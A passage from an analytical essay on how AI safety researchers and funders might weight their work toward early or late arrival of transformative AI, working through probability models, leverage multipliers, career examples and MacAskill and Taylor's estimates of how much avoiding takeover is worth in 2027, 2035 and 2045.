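This matters most for pessimists. A 10% chance of success with early arrival might mean that the chance is about 10% in every plausible scenario, in which case P(1 − P) is 0.09. Or it might mean that there is a one in five chance that the field is wrong about how hard alignment is and success is a toss-up, and no chance of success otherwise. The average of P(1 − P) is then 0.05, all of it from the scenario where things are better than they seem. A pessimist of the second kind should choose work that would help if alignment turned out to be moderately hard, even though that isn't the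 most likely case.

#### Whether to aim for better odds or a better chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that people who expect humanity to fail should try to maximise the log-odds of its survival. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes this goal for granted but rejects the attitude he recommended, which its author found depressing and demotivating.

Maximising the overall probability of survival and maximising its log-odds give the same answer on whether to weight work toward early or late arrival, because whatever raises one raises the other. The answer changes only if someone calculates the log-odds separately for each scenario and then averages them. P(1 − P) then no longer affects the comparison, and raising the chance of success from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts about as much as raising it from 24% to 76%. It is hard to see why anyone who cares about survival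 would divide labour on that basis.

#### Whether the level of risk matters

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that the exact probability of disaster hardly affects what people should do. Its author thought that any figure above 1% makes AI the most important existential risk, and that the list of worthwhile projects would be much the same at 1% as at 99%. The author also compared lowering the risk from 10% to 1% with lowering it from 99% to 90%. Both add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, so the starting point may matter little to someone comparing AI with nuclear war or pandemics.

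A commenter who works on setting priorities strongly disagreed, and would have preferred credible figures to billions of dollars for reducing risk. Such figures affect how long a company should delay a model to test it, and whether a country should race to build AGI first. The level also matters for the choice between early and late arrival. In the table above, moving from the pessimist's chances to the optimist's makes work on early arrival about twelve times as valuable relative to work on late arrival. Replacing Ord's forecast with any of the others discussed earlier would probably change that relative value less.

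### When the important decisions will be made

tlevin proposes to avoid asking when AI will reach some level of capability, and to ask instead when people will make the decisions that matter most. Some of these have probably been made already. Others will come shortly before or after AI becomes able to threaten human survival, and if humanity gets through that period, people will still have to decide what to use AI for. There may be no single deadline, so tlevin spreads the importance of the decisions over time and then adjusts for leverage. The post, published on the blog of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calls the result a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

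The importance figures are ones that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. The multipliers are tlevin's.

| Period | Share of importance | Multiplier | Product | DIAL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

The multipliers change whether the two-year master's degree described near the start is worth taking. The degree scores 63 points with or without them, while going straight to work scores 60 without them and 90 with them. The multiplier for the years after 2036 has no effect on the comparison, because the degree no longer makes a difference by then.

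The answer also depends on the length of the course. Suppose the same degree took one year, and the importance before 2029 were split equally between 2027 and 2028. At a multiplier of 3, the degree would be worth 94.5 points, against 90 for going straight to work, and it would remain the better choice up to a multiplier of 4. A student on the two-year course who could still do 60% of an ordinary job would break even at a multiplier of 3. These new calculations suggest that someone in this position should look for a shorter or part-time course before giving up on the degree.

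#### Where the multipliers come from

The figures of 3, 1 and 1/3 are crudely adapted from the median answers to a slightly different question in Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal staff survey. tlevin had little confidence in them, but thought the arguments for a larger difference between early and late arrival were about as good as those for a smaller one. One reader, a recent graduate with a master's degree, found the specific numbers clarifying and did not dispute them.

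Greenblatt's arguments for extra leverage concern scenarios in which AI arrives early, but tlevin applies the factor of 3 to every decision made before 2029. Some of those decisions, such as passing a law that companies will follow for twenty years, may matter mostly if AI arrives late. Even so, the two-year degree still comes out worse as long as more than a tenth of the importance before 2029 deserves the factor of 3 and the rest deserves a factor of 1.

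The multipliers also describe what one more person can add if everyone else's work stays the same. If many people read the post and moved to work on early arrival, the next person there would add less, and the factor of 3 would shrink. So the 44% is useful to somebody choosing a job, but isn't the share of the field's budget that should go to the years before 2029. tlevin compares these shares directly with the field's present division of effort, and was not sure that the two are far apart. That comparison would need an estimate of how quickly returns diminish in each period.

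If importance is spread evenly within 2029–2032 and half of the importance after 2036 falls after 2050, the post's figures imply an average multiplier of about 2.1 for decisions before 2031 and 0.75 for decisions from 2031 to 2050. A unit of work would then have 2.8 times as much leverage in the early period. The updated direct-work model implies a factor of 9 (a relevance ratio of 1.5 multiplied by a labour ratio of 6), while Cotton-Barratt's growth model gave 3. The staff's judgement, as tlevin adapted it, is much closer to the growth model, in which present work leads to further work. The staff may have been thinking of grants that build up the field, as a funder would, but the post does not give their reasons.

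With Greenblatt's importance figures, a leverage factor of 2.8 raises the ratio of early to late from about 0.5 to 1.5. Someone who accepted those figures but thought leverage was the same at every date would weight work toward late arrival instead, so the conclusion depends more on the survey answers than on anything else in the calculation.

### Why people who share a forecast can choose differently

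The estimates above treat a unit of work as the same whoever does it, but a person's age, job and skills can matter more than the forecast.

Forethought argues that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on early arrival, while funders should aim closer to 2035. If AI comes by 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money. Tens of billions of dollars would be difficult to spend usefully by then, because new organisations need time to grow and new researchers need training. Closer to 2035, there will be more organisations to support, and perhaps a long enough period in which money can hire human-level AI workers under human control. MacAskill and Taylor also considered the value of success at each date, but their advice to workers and funders differs because of how quickly each can put their resources to use.

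For individuals, *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* offers an exercise:

1. Write down the probability that AGI arrives in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. Write down what you would do if you were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would lower the chance of disaster.
4. Multiply each estimate by the probability of its date and follow the plan with the highest result.

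One reader, who expected AGI within five years, objected to the choice of years, and the author agreed that people could use others. A more serious problem is that the exercise counts a plan's value only in the year it was made for, although the plan can also help in other years.

The next table shows why that matters. It uses the averages of Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts, 36% for early arrival and 40% for late. The two people in the table both accept these probabilities, and their estimates of how much effort would change in each case are invented.

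| Person and plan | Effect if early | Effect if late | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at an AI company stays and works on monitoring | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| The engineer retrains for a career in policy | 0.5 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Student leaves university to assist on a current project | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The student finishes a doctorate | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |

The engineer should prepare for early arrival and the student for late arrival, although they agree on every probability. Under the exercise as written, the engineer would choose policy work, because monitoring scores 1.8 (0.36 × 5) and policy scores 2.0 (0.40 × 5). Those scores leave out the value of the monitoring work if AI comes late. Leaving university would be the better plan for the student only if early arrival were more than two and a half times as likely as late arrival.

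People may misjudge these effects, particularly their own. A reader of the essay thought that newcomers overestimate how long they need to train. A few had made useful contributions within a year, though they generally had backgrounds in machine learning, and several highly respected researchers had only a few years of experience. The reader also thought that one researcher in a field of 300 is more useful than one in a field of 1,500. If returns are logarithmic, the researchers are equally skilled, and total past work grows in proportion to the field, the researcher in the smaller field would be about five times as useful. A student who could do good work after one year instead of five should therefore reconsider the doctorate.

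Others make the opposite mistake. One reader of *Broad timelines* was relieved by Ord's argument for long projects, because they felt that people who are too young or have too few resources could do little about early arrival except in acute desperation. The reader wrote that a college student could throw away a career in the attempt, and could do so only once. This view is reasonable for many students, but it is also comfortable, and worth testing by applying for a few positions before settling on a ten-year plan.

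The exercise leaves out the value of testing. Another reader pointed out that a person who plans as if certain of the date sees no use in work that would show whether they are right about the date or their own ability. Revisiting the plan, even often, may not help if following it produces little new evidence. A few months on a real project can teach a student more about their likely effect than another round of estimates.

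How long to spend on such trials is uncertain. One reader applied a rule from the mathematics of choosing among options that appear one at a time, which is to spend about 37% of the available time looking before committing. With fifteen years until dangerous AI, that allows five or six years of exploration. If the reader's eight years of study, programming and early research also count, the total is 23 years and the allowance is about eight and a half, of which less than a year remains. The answer depends on when the search began, which the rule doesn't specify.

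Another comment on the essay warned against maximising one's own visible contribution, since joining a team or explaining why a project failed may help many other groups avoid the same mistake. A reader of Delaney's list suggested a table of interventions by arrival date, with a rough estimate of leverage in each cell, to find work that is useful at any date and gaps nobody is filling. The table would be more useful if it also listed who could do each kind of work, because a student who would need six years to qualify could not fill a gap in policy for early arrival in time.

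## Estimates of what success is worth in each scenario

Most of the calculations so far have treated avoiding AI takeover as equally valuable whenever transformative AI arrives. But people could keep control of AI and still end up under a dictatorship, in a ruinous war, or in a future far worse than it could have been. If the likelihood of these outcomes depends on when transformative AI arrives, so does the worth of success (w in the basic equation).

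William MacAskill and Mia Taylor made the main attempt to estimate w, in the note that Forethought published in January 2026. They estimate that avoiding takeover is worth more if full automation of AI R&D comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027 (by about 30–50%) or in 2045 (by about 55–90%). These differences largely cancel if late arrival means after 2030, because the late period then contains both their best date, 2035, and their worst, 2045.

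### Preventing takeover and improving what follows

MacAskill and Taylor distinguish two ways to affect the long-term future. "Takeover impact" comes from lowering the risk of AI takeover. "Trajectory impact" comes from making the future better if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing a coup carried out with AI. Trajectory work is worth more when takeover is unlikely, and preventing takeover is worth more when a world that avoids it is unlikely to be ruled by a tyrant.

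Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, combines the two in a formula. Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover. Let K be the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale where 0 is the value of a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. With b for what would happen without the work and x for what happens with it, the gain in a given scenario is

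(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact. Suppose a programme raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 70% to 71%, and the value of the future without takeover from 0.20 to 0.21. Its takeover impact is 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.002, and its trajectory impact is 0.71 × 0.01, or 0.0071.

For work against takeover, Px − Pb corresponds to c in the basic equation, and Kb corresponds to w. MacAskill and Taylor think that arguments about timelines often consider only c. Their formula is also incomplete, because it assumes that nobody can make a takeover less bad.

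### Three dates and what they change

Forethought's note considers full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

If transformative AI arrives by 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably build it. Better software will drive most of the progress, and capabilities may rise fast enough to give one company or government a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to dominate everyone else. Few governments, and few businesses outside the software industry, will have adopted much AI, and no binding international agreement will cover it.

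In the 2035 scenario, the United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance of leading instead, especially if it learns to make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project may have displaced today's leading companies, perhaps after a slump. People will have had about ten years to get used to AI at roughly its present level.

By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. AI will probably have been part of ordinary economic life for a long time, and safety researchers will have had twenty more years to work out what to do.

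#### Reasons for a better future with later arrival

MacAskill and Taylor have another reason to expect a slower takeoff at later dates. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or helping to produce more of them. It will probably automate the faster of these processes first. If AI arrives late, progress is therefore more likely to depend on producing chips, which takes longer than rewriting software.

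A slow takeoff gives institutions more warning, and more time to use AI systems that people still control to find and carry out solutions. The authors expect this to help most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent. They rank catastrophes such as pandemics first, followed by extreme concentration of power, damage to public reasoning, and the corruption of people's values.

Later arrival also allows eight to eighteen more years of progress in science, philosophy and the design of institutions. In the meantime, today's AI will spread. Officials with good AI tools may make better decisions, but AI propaganda makes agreement harder, and wider knowledge of biology helps both attackers and defenders. MacAskill and Taylor weakly expect the benefits to outweigh the harms.

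Ord gives a reason to think that the dates differ less than this. In a podcast interview with Wiblin (2026), he compared a new superintelligent system to a brilliant graduate, who would still need experience before running a large company. He thought gaining that experience could take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. If so, institutions might have some time to react even in the 2027 scenario. But an AI could help a small group seize power without being able to run a large company, so the delay gives less protection against a coup than against unemployment.

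#### Reasons for a worse future with later arrival

The main reason the authors give is China's growing influence. They think extreme concentration of power is much more likely if China wins the race than if the United States does. China could also have an advantage in a late takeoff, because it may be better at expanding industrial production quickly. A commenter in another discussion said that early arrival gives Chinese companies less chance of taking the lead, so American companies have less reason to rush.

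The other reason is that some risks build up with every year of waiting. Early AI might help people engineer pandemics before anyone has good defences. A great-power war may be especially likely just before superintelligence, when each side fears the other will soon dominate it. If those years are unusually dangerous, it is better to have fewer of them.

### The two authors' estimates

To put numbers on K, MacAskill and Taylor assumed that nearly all the expected value of the future lies in the chance of a near-best one. They each estimated the chance of meeting four conditions, given that people avoid takeover and meet the conditions above it in the list:

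1. No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of almost all the world's resources in the next century or so.
2. No other catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic, causes extinction or lasting damage to civilisation.
3. Enough of the people with influence have values that would lead them to good conclusions after careful reflection.
4. Those people don't fix their values too soon or fall for corrupting ideas, and they manage to bargain with people who want something else.

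A near-best future might still not follow. The authors had no strong opinion on how the probability of that last step varies with the date, so they set it to 1 throughout. The products are therefore useful for comparing dates, but they are not real probabilities of a near-best future.

| Chance of meeting the condition | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
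|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Recalculated product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.0436 | 0.0681 | 0.0420 |

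For Taylor's 2027 column, the product is 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21. Her 2045 figures give about 0.16, not the published 0.14. Correcting this lowers her ratio of the value of success in 2035 to its value in 2045 from 1.93 to 1.75. MacAskill's 2045 product is slightly too high, and correcting it raises his ratio from 1.58 to 1.62. Neither correction changes which date ranks first.

#### Where the differences come from

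Some of these numbers come from a calculation. For 2035, MacAskill gave a 75% chance that some country gains a decisive advantage, and an 80% chance that the United States, not China, wins the race. He put the risk of extreme concentration of power at 50% under China and between 10% and 20% under the United States, depending on the year. With 10% for the United States in 2035, the total risk is 0.75 × (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50), or 13.5%, which leaves his figure of 86.5%. Most of the other numbers are what Taylor calls "illegible guesses", made after thinking about the considerations.

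Taylor and MacAskill say that the main thing lowering the value of the future is concentration of power in the 2027 scenario and the influence of authoritarian governments in the 2045 scenario. Their table supports this only in part. From the 2035 scenario to the 2027 scenario, the first row falls by 5% for Taylor and 7% for MacAskill, while the values row falls by 12% and 18%. Part of the fall in the values row also reflects concentrated power, because both authors worry that even a group larger than 20, perhaps a hundred people, might include nobody with good values.

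MacAskill and Taylor agree that 2045 is worse than 2035, but neither fully shares the other's main reason. Most of the drop in MacAskill's estimate is in the values row, where he thinks a Chinese victory would do the most harm. More than half of the drop in Taylor's is in the last row, because she fears that ideas spread by AI will corrupt people's values. MacAskill rates that row almost the same in both years.

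Taylor's last row also adjusts for the competence of the societies that survive. A society that came through a very fast takeoff without a takeover, a coup or another catastrophe would have shown unusual competence. Coming through a slow takeoff would be easier, so she has more confidence in how the survivors of early arrival would handle the remaining problems.

### What early work has to achieve

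Taylor's published estimates make success in the 2035 scenario worth 1.29 times as much as success in the 2027 scenario, and MacAskill's make it worth 1.54 times as much. Someone who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore work on the 2027 scenario only if they could lower the risk there by more than 1.29 points (using Taylor's estimates) or 1.54 points (using MacAskill's). Without rounding, the thresholds are 1.31 and 1.56. This assumes that the two scenarios are equally likely.

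For direct work, the growth threshold is low. With logarithmic returns and growth of g a year, an extra unit of work does e^(8g) times as much for a deadline eight years earlier. This factor reaches 1.54 at 5.4% growth and about 5 at 20%. With square-root returns, reaching 1.54 takes growth of about 11%. So neglectedness alone seems to justify the authors' view that experienced researchers and policymakers should concentrate on early arrival.

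They limit this advice to people who can start immediately, and that limit matters more now. When they wrote it, almost two years remained until the end of 2027. By late 2026 only about one remained, so someone who needs a year of training can no longer help in the 2027 scenario. However, METR's report on Anthropic has made that scenario look more likely, which gives people who can start immediately a stronger reason to prepare for it.

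#### Why funders may be different

MacAskill and Taylor are less convinced that funders can pass the threshold, because skilled people would be scarce if AI comes soon and funders might be able to hire AI researchers if it comes later (see the previous section). A funder can also invest the money and spend it later. At 8.5% a year, the long-run return in Cook and Corlouer's model, a dollar grows to $1.92 in eight years. A dollar spent on the 2027 scenario would then have to do 2.5 to 3 times as much as a dollar spent near 2035.

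Even this is smaller than the factor of 5 from neglectedness. The advice to funders therefore depends on the claim that money is hard to spend well in a short time, so that an extra dollar before 2027 does much less than the field's small size would suggest. That claim is reasonable for tens of billions of dollars but less convincing for a foundation with a few million, which could fund an existing team.

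The chance to use AI systems as researchers later is also a weaker reason to wait than it was, because AI agents can already do research cheaply on problems where results can be scored.

A funder who plans for 2035 will also need to have money left then. Much of the safety community's wealth comes from investments in AI companies, which Forethought expects to be most valuable if transformative AI arrives soon. If it takes longer, a slump may reduce the value of those shares, or new companies may overtake the present leaders. Funders who want to prepare for late arrival therefore have a good reason to sell some of their shares.

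Staff at Coefficient Giving, a large funder, seem to have seen the question differently. The factor of 3 for decisions before 2029, which tlevin took from a survey of these staff, is well above MacAskill's threshold of 1.54. But the staff may have been thinking more about their own time than about their employer's money.

### The effect on early and late arrival

MacAskill and Taylor deliberately left out the probability of each date and compared three single years, whereas the basic equation compares two periods. Their estimates can be used in that equation if the 2027 scenario represents early arrival, and half of late arrivals are assumed to resemble the 2035 scenario and half the 2045 scenario. Using the recalculated products, success is worth 1.03 times as much with late arrival as with early arrival by Taylor's estimates, and 1.26 times as much by MacAskill's. If three quarters of late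 arrivals resemble the 2035 scenario instead, the figures are 1.17 and 1.41, respectively.

If success is worth the same in both scenarios, Ord's probabilities make direct work on early arrival 3.6 times as valuable as direct work on late arrival. Dividing by these figures lowers the ratio to between 2.5 and 3.5, so work on early arrival is still much more valuable. Cotton-Barratt's growth model, which suits field-building better, gives a ratio of only 1.2 with Ord's probabilities. The same adjustment puts it between 0.85 and 1.2, which is too close to 1 to favour either scenario.

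These adjustments are probably a little too large, because early arrival also includes 2029 and 2030, and both authors estimate that the future goes better if transformative AI arrives closer to 2035 than to 2027.

One reader of the note thought the safety community gives far too little priority to medium and late arrival, perhaps because of social pressures. That could be true, but the estimates of w only weakly support it.

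### Work to improve the future if people keep control

For trajectory work, Forethought tentatively recommends a focus on late arrival, with 2045 as its example, mainly because takeover is less likely then.

MacAskill and Taylor don't know whether later arrival would make the improvements themselves larger or smaller. Researchers have analysed some of the dangers in depth only in the last few years, including AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of what they do. With another decade or two, researchers could find much better projects. But if the safety community loses influence over AI companies, it will have more trouble interesting them in unpopular concerns such as the possible sentience of digital minds.

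The note gives no probabilities of takeover, but the invented optimist and pessimist from the previous section show how much those probabilities matter. The optimist put the chance of avoiding takeover at 70% with early arrival and 95% with late arrival, so the same improvement is worth 1.4 times as much if AI comes late. The pessimist put the chances at 10% and 50%, which makes it worth five times as much. If early arrival is 0.4 times as likely as late arrival, as Ord's forecast implies, a unit of work is better spent on the early case only if it achieves more than 3.4 times as much improvement there by the optimist's estimates, or more than 12.5 times as much by the pessimist's.

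For work against takeover, neglectedness and nearsightedness together gave early arrival an advantage of about 9. If its advantage is similar for trajectory work, the optimist should aim that work at early arrival and only the pessimist should follow Forethought's advice. Nobody has estimated the advantage for trajectory work. The field is small and young, which suggests a high figure, but many of its projects can't finish by 2030.

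In an interview with Wiblin, Ord gave two examples of such slow projects. He thought building a European or international alternative to a national AI programme would be pointless if AI were two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it were ten. The second is moral change, which he believes people underrate. Intellectuals around 1900 expected eugenics to become normal once it was possible, and would be surprised that people gained some of the necessary abilities but mostly chose not to use them. A comparable norm against reckless AI research might take decades to form.

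Preventing coups looks more urgent if transformative AI arrives early. Taylor put the chance of American dominance at 85% in the 2027 scenario, 55% in 2035 and 35% in 2045, and the risk of a coup in that case at 22%, 10% and 7%. The overall chance of an American coup is therefore about 19%, 5.5% and 2.5%. A safeguard that stopped one such coup in ten would prevent more than three times as much risk in 2027 as in 2035. Her estimates are therefore a reason to aim this kind of trajectory work at early arrival, unless takeover is so likely that there would seldom be a future to protect. The chance of concentrated power under China rises from 5% to 25% across the same scenarios, but the note's likely readers have less influence there.

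#### How much of the work this concerns

In his reply to *Broad timelines*, Greenblatt described the argument for weighting work toward late arrival that he found most sympathetic. It holds that a large share of all work should go to making the future better, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He accepted neither claim, though he was very uncertain. If the first claim is false, Forethought's advice on trajectory work affects only a small part of the field.

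The size of K bears on that first claim. With a 70% chance of avoiding takeover, raising K by one percentage point is worth 0.007. Lowering takeover risk by one point is worth 0.0021 on Taylor's estimate of K for 2027 and 0.00044 on MacAskill's. A point of K is worth about 3 times as much as a point of risk on her estimate and 16 times as much on his, so the case for trajectory work is much stronger on his estimate. However, a point of K may be far harder to gain. One participant in a related online discussion thought far more expected value was at stake in better futures, but still spent most of their time on preventing existential risk because there was so much they could do about it.

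Delaney lists "flourishing futures" among his reasons to focus on later arrival, though he cautions that autocracies may lead AI development by then. Overall, he still leans slightly towards focusing on early arrival.

### How easily the ranking changes

MacAskill and Taylor initially expected later arrival to lead to a better future, because very early arrival seemed chaotic. After making the estimates, they no longer found this obvious, mainly because they had underrated the chance that China would lead. They thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first.

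A small change in the estimates is enough to make success in 2027 worth slightly more than success in 2035. If Taylor raised her last two estimates for 2027 by four percentage points each and lowered the same two for 2035 by four points each, the products would be 0.243 for 2027 and 0.239 for 2035.

The estimates for other catastrophes may also overstate the value of waiting, because they fall by only two or three percentage points between 2027 and 2045. Replacing the second row with Cook and Corlouer's broader discount of 2% a year would cut the advantage of 2035 over 2027 from 31% to about 12% for Taylor, and from 56% to about 35% for MacAskill.

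#### Different views of a good future

The results depend heavily on the assumption that only a near-best future counts for much. Many people would disagree, and would call it a great success if humanity avoided takeover, tyranny and catastrophe and most people lived long, free lives. Suppose that such a future is worth half as much as a near-best one. The value for each date is then the product of the first two rows, multiplied by

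0.5 + 0.5 × (values × reflection)

This gives 0.47, 0.52 and 0.43 for Taylor, and 0.42, 0.45 and 0.40 for MacAskill. For both authors, success in 2035 is now worth only about 10% more than success in 2027. The disputed guesses about values and reflection matter much less, so people with this view can nearly ignore w when choosing between dates.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst-off favours even earlier development. Bostrom asks when to build superintelligence, not where to put safety work, but on his view success is worth less the later it comes, because some people will have died before it can help them. If 1% of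 those now alive die each year, moving success from 2027 to 2035 lowers its worth by about 8%, before any discount for later benefits. On MacAskill's estimates, the same delay raises the worth of success by more than half.

#### Different views of China

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* argues from a fairly utilitarian view that some of the usual reasons to dislike the Chinese Communist Party are less decisive over the long term than they seem. It concedes that a future under the party looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy, diversity or human rights for their own sake.

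Someone persuaded by this could give 2045 the same chance of good enough values as 2035. With MacAskill's other estimates unchanged, the advantage of 2035 over 2045 would fall from 62% to 14%. With Taylor's, it would fall only from 75% to 48%, because her main worry about 2045 is a different one. Opinions of China matter less when comparing 2027 with 2035, because MacAskill and Taylor both still expect the United States to be more likely to lead in those scenarios.

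#### Whether anyone can make such estimates

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026) objects more generally that claims about effects over billions of years are not credible, since experts on housing policy, who have plenty of data, still disagree about a policy's effects over twenty or thirty years.

This is a strong objection to the last two rows of the table, which concern how people's values will eventually develop. It is weaker against the first two, which cover about a century and describe familiar dangers such as coups and wars. On those two rows alone, success in 2035 is worth 4% more than success in 2027 by Taylor's estimates and 6% more by MacAskill's. Someone who trusts only those rows should choose between the dates based on how likely each one is and how much the work would change the risk of takeover.
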